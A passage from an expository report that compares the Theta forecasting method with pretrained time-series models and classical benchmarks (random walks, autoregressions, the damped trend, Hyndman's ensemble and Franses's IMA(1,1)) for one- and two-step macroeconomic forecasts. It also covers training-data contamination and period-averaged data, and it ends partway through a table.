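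Theta compares better with neural networks on quarterly data. *GIFT-Eval* (2024), a large benchmark collection, ranks an automatic version of Theta, which chooses among several variants, second of 21 methods on M4's quarterly series, while an early version of TimesFM ranks 12th. Automatic Theta ranks only 10th on M4's daily series and 14th on the hourly ones. *ModelRadar* (2025) shows a similar pattern. Automatic Theta came third by sMAPE on its quarterly series, behind a neural network and automatic exponential smoothing, but had only moderate scores on monthly data. Neither ranking includes TimesFM-3, so the quarterly result may not hold against the newest models. For yearly data, the best large-scale evidence is still M4 itself, where the Box–Cox version of Theta nearly matched the winning hybrid.

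The most favourable results for pretrained models come from *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a broader collection of 100 forecasting tasks that scores each method by its average error relative to a seasonal naive forecast. Measured by MASE, Chronos-2's error was 35.5 percent lower than the seasonal naive forecast's, while the error of a statistical ensemble that contains a version of Theta was 16.4 percent lower. These figures imply that Chronos-2's error was 23 percent lower than the ensemble's.

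That gap is weak evidence of how the methods would compare on a quarterly economic series. Only 12 of the tasks use macroeconomic datasets, and many of the others involve electricity demand, computer monitoring or shop sales at hourly or daily frequency. Many of these have thousands of observations and several overlapping cycles, which suit a large network but not a method that models only one seasonal pattern. Chronos-2 could also use explanatory variables, such as weather forecasts and promotions, where a task provided them. The ensemble failed to produce forecasts on four tasks, so Shchur and colleagues gave it the seasonal naive score on those.

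Ease of reproduction and use also matters in choosing a benchmark, alongside accuracy. Anyone can reproduce a Theta forecast from a short formula, whereas a pretrained model's forecast depends on a particular release of its weights, and TimesFM-3's licence allows only non-commercial use. A forecaster who claims to have the most accurate method available must now beat these models, but Theta remains much easier to use as a minimum standard.

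### Has the model already seen the answers?

A pretrained model learns to predict the series in its training collection. If that collection includes an M3 or M4 series along with its later values, the model may forecast that series well partly because it has memorized those values. M3's outcomes have been public since 2000, and the University of Nicosia gives 4 July 2018 as the release date for M4's. Theta cannot have this problem because it uses only the history of the series it is forecasting.

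*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) examined 401 datasets that researchers had used to test 22 pretrained models. Ebrahim and colleagues report that it found only about 6 percent of the datasets had never been in any model's training data, and that a 0.1 percent overlap between training and test data could move the average percentage error by 8 to 29 points.

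A model can also learn about the future indirectly. Castle and colleagues observe that some M4 series run past the dates when others end. A network trained on all of them could learn the effects of a recession from one series and apply them to another whose forecast period covers the same recession. This affects any method that learns across the whole collection, including Smyl's hybrid, though nobody knows how much it helped.

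The risk of earlier exposure to M4 data varies among the five models in the M4 comparison. The developers of the original Chronos trained it on M4's monthly series but held back the final 18 months, so its successor, Chronos-Bolt, may have been trained on the histories but probably not on the outcomes. It was still the least accurate of the five. TimesFM-3's documented training data include a collection built to exclude the GIFT-Eval test sets, one of which is M4 monthly. Its synthetic training data are undocumented, however, and Ebrahim and colleagues conclude that nobody can determine whether the models were exposed to M4 in training. The 2018 entries are the cleanest comparison in that table because entrants submitted their forecasts before the outcomes were public.

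Current collections mostly rely on developers to disclose their training data. GIFT-Eval's maintainers ask developers what their models trained on and flag the affected results. Shchur and colleagues go further by requiring developers to report, task by task, whether any part of a dataset was in the training data, even if it was only the early part. They then replace the model's results on those tasks with the scores of Chronos-Bolt, whose developers reported no overlap with the collection. They replaced 28 percent of the results for Moirai-2.0 and 10 percent for TimesFM-2.5. *TS-ICL* (2026), which presents a newer model, leaves both out of its main comparison for this reason.

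Substitution keeps all the models on the same 100 tasks and seems to do little harm. When Shchur and colleagues left out Moirai-2.0 and dropped the ten affected tasks instead, the order of the other models did not change. But the rule depends on honest and complete reporting. It also counts a dataset as unseen if the model trained on it only at another frequency. This is a sizeable gap for economic data, because a model trained on monthly industrial production has in effect seen the quarterly averages.

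The only sure way to keep test values out of a model's training data is to score forecasts of values that did not exist when the developers trained it. Evaluators can either wait months for outcomes or use a recent period and check it against each model's release date. Ebrahim and colleagues took the second approach with 101 American macroeconomic series for January 2025 to June 2026, and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between TimesFM-3 and the classical methods.

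## The record on macroeconomic series

Few published studies report Theta's accuracy one period ahead on a named economic variable, and even fewer report it two periods ahead. The best one-step evidence comes from a study of annual measures of human development, in which Theta's root mean squared error (RMSE) was 5 to 16 percent lower than that of a random walk. However, the study did not test a random walk with drift, the more obvious benchmark for series that rise in most years.

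### Studies that include Theta

*Forecasting human development with an improved Theta method based on forecast combination* (Mattera, Scepi and Kaur, 2025) forecasts the Human Development Index one year ahead for 142 countries. The United Nations Development Programme compiles this index from life expectancy, schooling and income per head. The study also forecasts each component.

Three broader comparisons test Theta on economic data but average its errors over longer periods. Ebrahim and colleagues used FRED-MD, a database of monthly American series that economists often use to compare forecasting models. Shchur and colleagues ran an automatic version of Theta on FRED-MD, its quarterly counterpart FRED-QD and several other economic collections. In *Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive* (2021), Godahewa, Bergmeir and colleagues re-ran Theta on the series from the tourism competition.

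The last two columns of the table give Theta's RMSE divided by the random walk's. "Real-time data" means the figures that forecasters had at the time, before later revisions.

| Study | Variables and sample | Periods ahead | Main rivals | Real-time data? | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mattera and colleagues | Human Development Index and components; annual, 142 countries, 1990–2022 | 1 year | Random walk, SES, ARIMA | No | Index 0.84, schooling 0.85, life expectancy 0.92, income 0.95 | Not forecast |
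| Ebrahim and colleagues | 101 FRED-MD series; monthly, United States, 2005–2026 | 18 months | ARIMA, ETS, pretrained models | No | Not given separately | Not given separately |
| Shchur and colleagues | 51 indicators each from FRED-MD and FRED-QD; American consumer spending; six quarterly variables for 33 economies; tourism | 12 months, 8 quarters or 5 years | Random walk with and without drift, ARIMA, ETS, pretrained models | No | Not given separately | Not given separately |
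| Godahewa and colleagues | Tourism competition series; yearly, quarterly and monthly | As in the competition | SES, ETS, ARIMA | Not stated | Not given separately | Not given separately |

On the FRED-MD series, an automatic ARIMA program had the lowest average MASE over the 18 months, at 0.540. The average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA scored 0.556, and TimesFM-3 scored 0.607. Theta was not significantly worse than the best method, but all 101 series cover the same 18 months of one economy, so the test could easily have missed a real difference of several percent.

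The same study gives separate results for the last eight months, November 2025 to June 2026. ARIMA again came first, with an average MASE of 0.722. TimesFM-3 scored 0.857 and beat only the naive benchmarks, so Theta was more accurate than TimesFM-3.

Across the 100 tasks that Shchur and colleagues assembled, automatic Theta's average error was 11 percent lower than the seasonal naive forecast's. Most of those tasks are not macroeconomic, so the figure doesn't show how well the method forecasts GDP or inflation. The project also publishes results for each task online, including automatic Theta's score on FRED-QD, but that score is an average over eight quarters.

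The tourism results differ by frequency.

| Average MASE | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 3.02 | 1.66 | 1.65 |
| ETS | 3.40 | 1.59 | 1.53 |
| ARIMA | 3.78 | 1.78 | 1.59 |
| SES | 3.25 | 3.21 | 3.31 |

Theta had the lowest average error of the four on yearly data, but ETS was 4 percent more accurate on quarterly series and 7 percent on monthly ones. Theta's yearly lead depends on a minority of series. The median MASE was 2.36 for Theta, 2.37 for ETS and 2.44 for SES, so the choice made little difference for a typical series. SES had large errors on quarterly and monthly data, probably because it lacked seasonal adjustment.

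### The Human Development Index

Mattera and colleagues ran a rolling-origin evaluation with a moving window of 15 years. For each variable, this produced 18 forecasts per country, covering 2005 to 2022, and 2,556 forecasts in all. They compared standard Theta with three simple methods and with a version of Theta that estimates θ from the data. They also proposed a new version, θ-comb, which replaces the SES forecast of the θ = 2 line with an average of forecasts from SES, ARIMA and the last value. Like standard Theta, θ-comb then gives equal weight to this average and the extended straight line.

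The table divides each method's average error across countries by the random walk's. MAE is the mean absolute error.

| Error relative to random walk | Index, RMSE | Index, MAE | Schooling, RMSE | Life expectancy, RMSE | Income, RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Theta, estimated θ | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| θ-comb | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
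| ARIMA | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| SES | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

SES did no better than the random walk on any variable, which suggests that the best α was usually close to 1. Smoothing therefore contributed almost nothing, and Theta's advantage must have come from the half trend it adds. The advantage was smallest for income, which rises and falls with the business cycle, and larger for schooling, which tends to grow more steadily.

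ARIMA had a slightly lower MAE than standard Theta on all four variables but a higher RMSE. Its errors were typically smaller, but more of them were large, as one might expect when a model is selected automatically from 15 observations. Estimating θ also made Theta less accurate, so a method with fewer parameters to estimate seems safer on series this short.

### The missing drift benchmark

A rough calculation indicates how a random walk with drift might have done. A random walk without drift misses all of a country's growth, so its mean squared error is the square of average growth plus the variance of the shocks. If α is 1, Theta misses half the growth, so its mean squared error includes only a quarter of the squared growth. The two published errors are then enough to calculate average growth and the size of the shocks.

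For the index, average growth comes out at about 0.8 times the size of a typical shock. A random walk with drift, estimated from the 14 changes in each window, would then have an RMSE about 0.80 times that of the plain random walk. The ratio would be 0.82 for schooling, 0.91 for life expectancy and 0.95 for income. This calculation allows for sampling error in the estimated slopes, but it treats the average country as a single series with steady growth. If it is roughly right, the drift benchmark would have matched Theta on income and slightly beaten it on the other three variables.

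### Why combining forecasts helped

θ-comb's RMSE for the index was 5 percent lower than standard Theta's, and its MAE was 8 percent lower. It had the lower RMSE in 74 percent of the countries. Mattera and colleagues credit the benefits of combining several forecasts, but θ-comb also extends more of the trend. SES and the last value both give flat forecasts of the θ = 2 line. If the ARIMA forecast includes a full drift, averaging the three adds a third of the slope, and half of that reaches the final forecast. θ-comb then extends about two-thirds of the trend, compared with half in standard Theta.

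The study's other comparisons fit this explanation. An average of SES, ARIMA and the last value, applied directly to the index, had an RMSE of 59.8, worse than standard Theta's 57.9. (The study does not state the unit, but it is probably 0.0001 on the index's 0-to-1 scale.) Two of these three forecasts have no trend. Using the same average within Theta cut the RMSE to 55.1.

The gain nearly disappeared when the weights depended on each method's past error variance, with an RMSE of 55.8 outside Theta and 55.2 within it. Such weights would probably favour ARIMA, the only one of the three methods that can extend a trend. Theta's decomposition thus seems to have helped mainly when the combined forecasts had too little trend.

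More elaborate weights made θ-comb less accurate. Its RMSE rose to 60.0 with weights that also used the correlations between the methods' errors, and to 57.6 with weights from a constrained regression. With 15 observations, the errors in estimating such weights can easily exceed any benefit.

### What the short annual series can show

The study's 142 countries are enough to show that adding some trend improved one-year forecasts on average, but not which method is best for a particular country. Even if forecast errors are independent, an RMSE computed from 18 of them has a standard error of about 17 percent. Comparing two methods on the same years is more precise, because the same shocks affect both, but 18 years is still a small sample.

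The 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic affected most of the countries at once, so the countries are not independent tests. Mattera and colleagues report a probability of about 2 in a billion that a difference in RMSE as large as the one between θ-comb and Theta would arise by chance. If their test treated the countries as independent, it greatly overstated the strength of the evidence.

The sample also excludes countries without complete data since 1990, and some of these may have developed especially erratically. Each window covers only 15 years, so noise in the estimated slope matters, and halving the trend could help more here than on 60 years of quarterly GDP. The study covers only one-year-ahead forecasts, so it doesn't show how quickly Theta's advantage grows or fades with the horizon.

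### Trending, wandering and mean-reverting series

The drift formula helps explain why results should differ between variables. The table gives the RMSE, relative to a random walk, that three methods would have on three artificial quarterly series. The series have histories long enough to make estimation error negligible. The trending series grows by 0.5 percent a quarter on average, with permanent shocks of about 1 percent. The wandering series has the same shocks but no growth. The mean-reverting series follows a first-order autoregression with a coefficient of 0.8, so a fifth of any gap from the mean closes each quarter.

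| Series | Theta, 1 step | Theta, 2 steps | Random walk with drift, 1 step | Random walk with drift, 2 steps | Autoregression, 1 step | Autoregression, 2 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trending | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Wandering | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean-reverting | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

These figures are calculations, not test results, and real series are less regular. Real GDP and the consumer price level usually behave most like the trending series. Theta should forecast them more accurately than a plain random walk, but less accurately than a random walk with drift if growth continues at its past rate. If growth has slowed, Theta may be more accurate than the random walk with drift because it projects only half the past trend.

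Exchange rates are the usual example of a series that behaves much like a random walk. Theta can improve little on the random walk forecast for such series, and using it adds little error. Even with only 15 observations, noise in the fitted slope would raise Theta's error above the random walk's by about 1 percent one step ahead and 2 percent two steps ahead.

Interest rates also wander, though they can move in one direction for months. In the FRED-MD test, TimesFM-3's average error was high partly because it extended the 2024 cuts in short-term rates much too far. Theta's trend is half the average slope of the whole history, which was 20 years in that test, so a recent run of cuts affects it much less.

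Unemployment and the growth rate of output tend to return towards a mean, though the mean itself may shift. Theta does not model this return to a mean. On the artificial series with a coefficient of 0.8, its best α is about 0.88, which makes it nearly a random walk, so an autoregression does better. But estimating the autoregression's coefficients from 40 quarters of data would cut its one-step advantage over the random walk from about 5 percent to 3.

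Inflation is harder to classify. When it wanders but also contains temporary noise, SES can forecast it well, and Theta's trend may make the forecast worse. Suppose inflation fell for decades and levelled off long ago, but a line fitted to the whole period still slopes down by 0.2 points a year. With α at 0.3, Theta's forecast for the next year is 0.33 points below the SES forecast, according to the drift formula.

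The choice between levels and growth rates also changes the benchmark. A random walk in the level of GDP implies zero growth next quarter, while a random walk in the growth rate repeats the latest growth. If growth averages 0.5 percent, with independent shocks that have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the RMSE is 1.12 points for the zero-growth forecast and 1.41 for the repeated one. Beating "the random walk" is therefore much less impressive if the random walk was in growth rates. Ebrahim and colleagues forecast the FRED-MD series as raw levels, so their scores can't be compared with those from studies of growth rates.

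Real-time data would probably narrow the gaps in the table. When α is 1, Theta and the random walk both start from the latest published figure, so any error in that figure carries into both forecasts. If that error has half the variance of a quarterly shock, Theta's one-step ratio for the trending series rises from 0.92 to 0.94. The study of human development used revised data, so its ratios may overstate the advantage a forecaster would have had at the time.

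### How often macroeconomists use Theta

Theta seems to be uncommon in macroeconomics, where random walks and autoregressions are the usual benchmarks. This impression comes from examples rather than a systematic count. *LLM-Powered CPI Prediction Inference with Online Text Time Series* (2025) describes four widely used models for forecasting inflation. They include a random walk, an autoregression and a model that adds unemployment, but not Theta. The paper calls the random walk surprisingly powerful for US inflation after 1984.

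Central-bank research has also examined simple inflation forecasts. *Inflation Forecasting in Nepal* (Panta, 2021) compared seasonal dummies, Holt–Winters smoothing, ARIMA models, autoregressions and an unobserved-components model for Nepal's central bank. An autoregression with autocorrelated errors performed best. *Forecasting Inflation with a Simple and Accurate Benchmark* (Pincheira), a working paper from the Central Bank of Chile, proposed a family of seasonal ARIMA models for inflation in several countries. Unlike Theta, these models have no drift.

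In the master's thesis *Multi-Horizon Forecast Comparison of Linear and Non-linear Methods for GDP Growth*, Xing tested 13 single-series models on GDP growth and inflation in four European countries. An autoregression with a fixed number of lags performed best, and Xing proposed it as the benchmark. Franses proposed another alternative from econometrics, an IMA(1,1).

Recent tests of pretrained models on economic data also use economists' usual methods as benchmarks. *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (2024) compares such models on FRED-MD with Bayesian vector autoregressions and factor models, which forecast many variables together. *MACROCAST* (2026) presents a pretrained model designed for real-time forecasting and reports its errors relative to a first-order autoregression at horizons of one to twelve months. It scores the forecasts against figures published with a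 six-month delay. A similar test of Theta would provide much of the missing short-horizon evidence.

Forecasting researchers outside macroeconomics treat Theta as a standard method. Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues (2026) chose Theta, ETS and ARIMA as three commonly used models for *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors*, their study of 14,407 monthly M4 series. Some economists also work on Theta. Sbrana and Silvestrini (2024) developed a new version in a Bank of Italy working paper, *The structural Theta method and its predictive performance in the M4-Competition*. They found that it outperformed the other variants, but they tested it on M4, not on a set of named economic variables.

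The difference probably arises partly because macroeconomists often want to know how interest rates or unemployment affect inflation, which a single-series method cannot show. They also tend to convert trending data into growth rates before modelling, which removes most of the trend that Theta would extend. For series left in levels, Theta is often close to an average of two random-walk forecasts that economists already know.

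Some software for macroeconomists now includes Theta. The documentation for macroforecast's *theta_method* recommends it as a quick baseline for more elaborate models. It gives the forecast as the average of the extended straight line and an SES level, but does not specify whether SES runs on the θ = 2 line or on the original series. Users have reason to check this before relying on the results, because the choice affects the forecast. If GDP is 4 percent below its fitted line after a recession, the θ = 2 line is 8 percent below it, and averaging the two lines gives a forecast close to the current level. Averaging the straight line with the original series would instead forecast an immediate jump of about 2 percent.

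## Choosing a benchmark for one and two steps ahead

For some series, random walks and autoregressions are better benchmarks than Theta, although macroeconomists may use them partly out of habit. How hard Theta is to beat depends on whether the series grows steadily, returns to a mean or consists of averages of daily or monthly values.

### The case for Theta

Zaborowski and colleagues say Theta, ETS and ARIMA are widely used as benchmarks because they are easy to implement, quick to run and robust across many kinds of series. Theta is also simpler than the other two because it needs no model selection. Automatic ETS and ARIMA programs compare many candidate models and keep one, so a single new observation can change which model they select and therefore the forecast. Standard Theta always has the same form, and the forecaster estimates only a straight line, α and sometimes a starting level,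 which is feasible even with the 13 observations in M4's shortest annual series.

Theta is also harder to beat than a random walk when a series tends to grow. A forecaster who beats a random walk on such a series may have predicted only that growth would continue. Theta already includes half of that growth, and its smoothing removes some of the temporary noise, so predicting growth or filtering out noise gives a forecaster less of an advantage over Theta than over a random walk.

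The main argument against Theta is that it always projects half the slope of the fitted trend line, so it cannot project the full trend of a steadily growing series, return to a mean or continue recent momentum. The one-month-ahead evidence from M3 also gives no reason to prefer it to SES, the damped trend or Comb. Theta is a sensible default for someone who has thousands of series to forecast or knows little about the one at hand, but an economist forecasting GDP or unemployment usually knows enough to choose a benchmark that is harder to beat.

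### Random walks with and without drift

The random walk has no parameters, so nobody can weaken it as a benchmark by estimating it poorly. This is an advantage because the scores of M3's simple methods improved considerably when later researchers re-ran them. The random walk is also the natural benchmark for exchange rates and share prices, where the usual question is whether anyone can predict changes at all, but it is too easy to beat when a series is growing.

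A random walk with full drift is the obvious alternative, and for steady growth it is better than Theta. Suppose quarterly output growth averages 0.5 percent with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, and growth in one quarter carries no information about the next. The best α is then 1, and Theta forecasts growth of 0.25 percent a quarter. One quarter ahead, its RMSE is

√(0.6² + 0.25²) = 0.65

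Forecasting average growth instead gives an RMSE of 0.60, the standard deviation of growth itself. For growth over two quarters, the variance of the shocks doubles and so does the growth that Theta misses:

√(2 × 0.6² + 0.5²) = 0.98

The full-drift forecast has an RMSE of √(2 × 0.6²), or 0.85.

| RMSE, percentage points | One quarter | Two quarters |
|---|---|---|
| No growth (random walk) | 0.78 | 1.31 |
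| Half of average growth (Theta, α = 1) | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Average growth (random walk with drift) | 0.60 | 0.85 |

A forecaster who knew only the average growth rate would therefore beat Theta by 8 percent one quarter ahead and by 14 percent two quarters ahead, so beating Theta by those margins should not count as skill.

Zarnowitz (1992), in *On Short-Term Predictions of General Economic Conditions*, used a similar benchmark that always forecasts the average change over the evaluation period. Its RMSE equals the standard deviation of the outcomes, which is easy to calculate afterwards, but no forecaster could have known that average in advance. In the example, estimating average growth from 40 past quarters instead of knowing it raises the one-quarter RMSE only from 0.60 to 0.61. Even with five quarters of data, forecasting the full estimated average is more accurate than forecasting half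 of it.

The calculation assumes that growth continues at its past rate. Half the past average is the better forecast if future growth falls below three-quarters of that average, which is 0.375 percent a quarter here. If growth slowed to 0.25 percent, the one-quarter-ahead RMSEs would swap, to 0.60 for Theta and 0.65 for the full drift. The choice between them therefore depends on how likely a lasting slowdown seems.

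A simulation by Castle and colleagues suggests that halving the trend reduces accuracy more when the trend is strong. They generated 10,000 artificial annual series with occasional large shocks and forecast six years ahead from 28 observations. They compared THIMA.log, which halves the trend, with Cardt, which combines THIMA.log, an autoregression and a forecast based on average growth. When growth averaged about 1 percent a year, the two had almost the same sMAPE (13.0 percent). At 5 percent growth, the sMAPE was 14.7 percent for Cardt and 16.6 percent for THIMA.log. Other differences between the methods may explain part of this gap, which would probably be smaller one year ahead.

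### Autoregressions

An autoregression suits series that return to a mean, such as unemployment or output growth. It can also use momentum. If successive growth rates in the output example had a correlation of 0.3, an autoregression in growth would have an RMSE about 5 percent lower than the average-growth forecast at one quarter and 3 percent lower for growth over two quarters. Estimating the extra coefficient from 40 quarters would reduce the one-quarter gain by roughly one percentage point.

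Castle and colleagues warn that autoregressions can produce quite wild forecasts in small samples unless the forecaster takes precautions. Autoregressions can also become biased if the mean shifts. Suppose the unemployment rate used to return to 5 percent but now returns to 7, and the autoregressive coefficient is 0.8. An autoregression with the old mean will forecast 0.4 points too low each quarter, on average, until new data change the estimates. A random walk has no such bias once unemployment has settled near 7 percent.

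Castle and colleagues correct for shifts like this by adding part of the recent forecast errors to the next forecast. Adding all of the latest error would remove the bias but also carry that quarter's noise into the forecast, so they average two recent errors, limit the size of the result and add half of it. The correction made one-step forecasts more accurate on M4's yearly, quarterly, daily and hourly series, while on monthly and weekly data the gains and losses were similar. A plain autoregression is easier to explain as a benchmark, but it may be too easy to beat after a break in the data. Including a random walk as a second benchmark will show whether this has happened.

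### Damped trend, Comb and automatic selection

The damped trend is the most flexible of the single smoothing methods. Gardner and McKenzie list eleven methods that result from particular values of its parameters, including SES, SES with drift and random walks with and without drift. Fitting the damped trend therefore selects among these methods without a separate step. When Gardner and McKenzie started from a line through all the observations, the best fit was a random walk with full drift for 24 percent of M3's yearly series, but only 6 percent of the quarterly ones. A random walk without drift was almost never the best fit. They also cite a review of forecasting in operational research that describes the damped trend as a fair standard for judging every other method.

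One step ahead, the damped trend usually projects more of the current slope than Theta does. By default, R's exponential smoothing routine keeps the damping parameter between 0.8 and 0.98, according to R Documentation's *Exponential smoothing state space model*, so the first-step forecast includes at least 80 percent of the current slope. That slope can reflect recent growth, while Theta's comes from the whole history. Relying on recent growth helps when growth has changed for good and hurts when the latest movements are mostly noise. The damped trend also has more parameters to estimate, which can be a problem with 15 annual observations.

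Comb reduces the risk by averaging SES, Holt's method and the damped trend. At one step, SES adds no slope, Holt's method adds all of it and the damped trend adds most, so the average adds roughly 60 to 66 percent if the three agree on the slope. Comb therefore projects a similar amount of growth to Theta, but it uses more recent information about the trend. It is also harder to beat than its simplicity suggests. According to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions*, only one of the six pure machine-learning entries that were less accurate than Comb in M4 beat even Naive2.

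Automatic ETS and ARIMA programs can adapt to more kinds of series. An ARIMA program can choose a random walk, a full drift, a return to a mean or continuing momentum, so it covers most of the cases where Theta is weak. However, automatic selection can also choose a poor model. Gardner notes that, on the M3 data, using the damped trend for every series compared well with selecting a model for each one by statistical criteria. Neither program is always better than the other. *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), a test of a type of neural network, reports a lower OWA for ETS (0.900) than for ARIMA (0.917), whereas ARIMA came first on the American monthly series in FRED-MD.

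### Hyndman's ensemble benchmark

If no single method is reliably best, an average of several may be a better benchmark. Srihari Jaganathan proposed this idea at a forecasting conference, and Hyndman tested it in the post *A forecast ensemble benchmark*. He compared four methods (the seasonal naive forecast, ETS, ARIMA and Theta), individually and in every possible equally weighted average, for a total of 15 options. On the M3 data, the average of ETS, ARIMA and Theta had the lowest MASE at every frequency.

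| MASE on M3 | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ETS, ARIMA and Theta | 2.69 | 1.06 | 0.83 | 1.81 |
| Theta | 2.77 | 1.12 | 0.86 | 2.27 |
| ETS | 2.86 | 1.17 | 0.87 | 1.81 |
| ARIMA | 2.96 | 1.19 | 0.87 | 1.83 |
| Seasonal naive | 3.17 | 1.43 | 1.15 | 3.09 |

The average improved on Theta by 3 to 5 percent on the yearly, quarterly and monthly series. These figures are slightly too high, because the average was picked as the best of 15 combinations on the same data used to measure its accuracy. But the gain is probably real, because the same average also beat Theta in the 2026 tests on monthly M4 series, where nobody chose it by looking at the results. Hyndman also reports that it did well at almost all horizons, though the table shows only the average across horizons.

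The three methods have different weaknesses. ARIMA can continue momentum or return to a mean, ETS can follow a recent trend, and Theta limits the error when either of the others extrapolates too far. Their average takes longer to run than Theta alone and depends on the model-selection steps of two programs, so anyone using it as a benchmark should record the software versions. It also needs its own prediction intervals, because Hyndman's code reuses those from ETS, which don't describe the errors of the average.

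Beating this average is a much more serious test of a new method than beating a random walk. Hyndman, who was handling submissions to a forecasting journal, complained that every week he received papers whose new methods failed to beat even the simplest benchmark.

### Franses's IMA(1,1)

Franses objects that the random walk, the usual benchmark for one-step economic forecasts, rarely fits macroeconomic or business data. The proposed replacement, an IMA(1,1), adds one coefficient:

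forecast = last value + m × last forecast error

Suppose the last value was 110, the forecast for it was 107, and m is −0.4. The new forecast is 110 − 0.4 × 3, or 108.8, because the model treats 40 percent of the 3-point surprise as temporary. If m were positive, the new forecast would be above 110, further in the direction of the surprise.

Franses gives six reasons for preferring this model. Two were described earlier: averaged random walks, which give a positive m, and permanent shocks mixed with temporary noise, which give a negative one. A model in which each shock moves both the series and its underlying level also leads to an IMA(1,1), as does correcting each forecast by part of the last error, as in exponential smoothing. These last three are closely related because in each the forecaster must decide how much of the latest surprise will last. Franses also cites two studies, from 1982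 and 1995, that found the model in a range of macroeconomic series.

The fifth reason is Theta's success in competitions. Franses writes that Theta and the IMA(1,1) have the same forecasting function, but they match only if the IMA(1,1) has an added drift of half the fitted slope. If the slope in the example is 2 and the earlier forecast already included the drift, Theta's forecast is 109.8, one point above the IMA(1,1) forecast. Theta's record on growing series therefore doesn't support a benchmark without drift.

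The last reason is long memory, in which the influence of old values fades very slowly. Franses shows that an IMA(1,1) with m = −0.9 can resemble a standard long-memory model. The two models differ most in their weight on the newest value, which matters most for a one-step forecast. That weight is 0.1 in the IMA(1,1) and 0.3 in the long-memory model.

The best argument for the proposal is that one estimated coefficient can handle both noisy data and averaged data, while SES handles only noise. However, Franses offers no forecast comparison to show how much this helps. The proposal also omits drift, which makes forecasts of a growing series less accurate. In the output example, even the best m (about 0.28) gives a one-quarter RMSE of 0.74, compared with 0.65 for Theta and 0.60 for the full drift. An IMA(1,1) without drift suits inflation or an interest rate, but GDP or a price level needs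 an estimated drift.

### When the data are averages

Many published economic figures are averages. A monthly exchange rate, for example, is usually the mean of the daily rates. Changes in such averages are partly predictable even when the daily changes are not. If a currency rose during March, its March average is below its value at the end of the month, so the April average will probably be higher than the March average.

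If the underlying values follow a random walk and each published figure is the average of k of them, successive changes in the averages have a correlation of

(k² − 1) / [2(2k² + 1)]

The correlation is one-sixth for k = 2 and approaches one-quarter as k increases. In an IMA(1,1) the correlation equals m / (1 + m²), so m is 0.27 when the correlation is one-quarter. The matching α is 1.27, so the forecast is the last value plus 27 percent of the last forecast error.

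Standard software doesn't allow an α above 1. The default upper limit in R's exponential smoothing routine is 0.9999, and when the maximum-likelihood option in statsmodels estimates an α above 1, the code resets it to 0.9998. Theta then adds half the fitted slope to the last average and leaves out the momentum. Leaving drift aside, its one-step mean squared error is 1 + m², or 1.07, times the lowest achievable from the averages, which puts its RMSE about 3.5 percent above the minimum. At two steps the excess is only 1.4 percent, because new shocks account for more of the error.

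If a method beats Theta by 3 percent on such a series, the gain may be only an effect of the averaging. An ARIMA program can estimate a positive m, so an IMA(1,1) is the better benchmark when only averages are available. R users can also lift the limit on α by choosing the routine's "admissible" setting.

A forecaster with daily data can do much better by starting from the latest daily value. *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* (2025), a discussion paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, compared two forecasts of next month's average exchange rate. One repeated this month's average, and the other used the rate at the end of the month. For a simulated daily random walk, the end-of-month forecast had an RMSE 27 percent lower at one month and 6 percent lower at three. The same calculation gives a reduction of about 10 percent at two months. These gaps are larger than the 3.5 percent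 lost to the limit on α.

The paper then tested models that used daily or month-end data against both benchmarks. A bilateral rate is the price of one currency in another, an effective rate is an average against several trading partners, and a real rate adjusts for differences in prices. The first column of figures gives the RMSE of the month-end benchmark divided by that of the month-average benchmark. The other columns give the range, across four models, of the share of countries in which a model was significantly more accurate than each benchmark one month ahead.

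| Exchange rate | Month-end RMSE ÷ month-average RMSE | Models beat month-average benchmark | Models beat month-end benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal, bilateral | 0.76 | 74–80% | 3–4% |
| Real, bilateral | 0.87 | 77–81% | 19–31% |
| Nominal, effective | 0.96 | 49–54% | 28–37% |
| Real, effective | 0.97 | 52–65% | 41–56% |

For bilateral rates, nearly all of the models' apparent skill disappears against the right benchmark. The 3 to 4 percent that remains is no more than a 5 percent test would produce by chance. But for effective rates, the models beat even the harder benchmark in many countries. *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* also surveys 19 earlier studies of average effective rates and 18 of average bilateral rates, and finds that all of them used the easier benchmark.

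Oil prices show a similar pattern. In *The New Benchmark for Forecasts of the Real Price of Crude Oil*, Benmoussa, Ellwanger and Snudden found that estimating models from end-of-period prices greatly improved their forecasts, but not enough to beat the last end-of-period price. Snudden's *Predictability of Aggregated Time Series* also recommends estimating forecasting models from end-of-period observations.

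A Theta user can follow this advice by running the method on month-end values and using the result as the forecast of next month's average. This works for exchange rates, interest rates and commodity prices. GDP measures a flow over the whole quarter, so it has no end-of-quarter value. The practical way to allow for momentum in GDP is therefore to use an autoregression in growth or an IMA(1,1) with drift.

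### Which benchmarks to report

Any single benchmark can mislead, and Zarnowitz recommends judging forecasts by "more than one yardstick". For example, American survey forecasts of annual inflation for 1980–89 had an RMSE 26 percent lower than forecasts that repeated the previous year's rate, but 61 percent lower than forecasts that used the average of the previous four years. Inflation fell sharply early in the decade, which left the four-year average badly out of date. For 1969–79, the same survey's RMSE was only 2 percent lower than the first benchmark's and 7 percent lower than the second's.

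Forecasters should therefore report at least two benchmarks and choose them before seeing the results. One should be a minimum standard that every reader understands, usually a random walk from the latest available value. The other should be the strongest simple method for that type of series. The table gives a starting point, based on the calculations above and the limited evidence from real data.

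| Type of series | Main benchmark, one step | Main benchmark, two steps | Also report |
|---|---|---|---|
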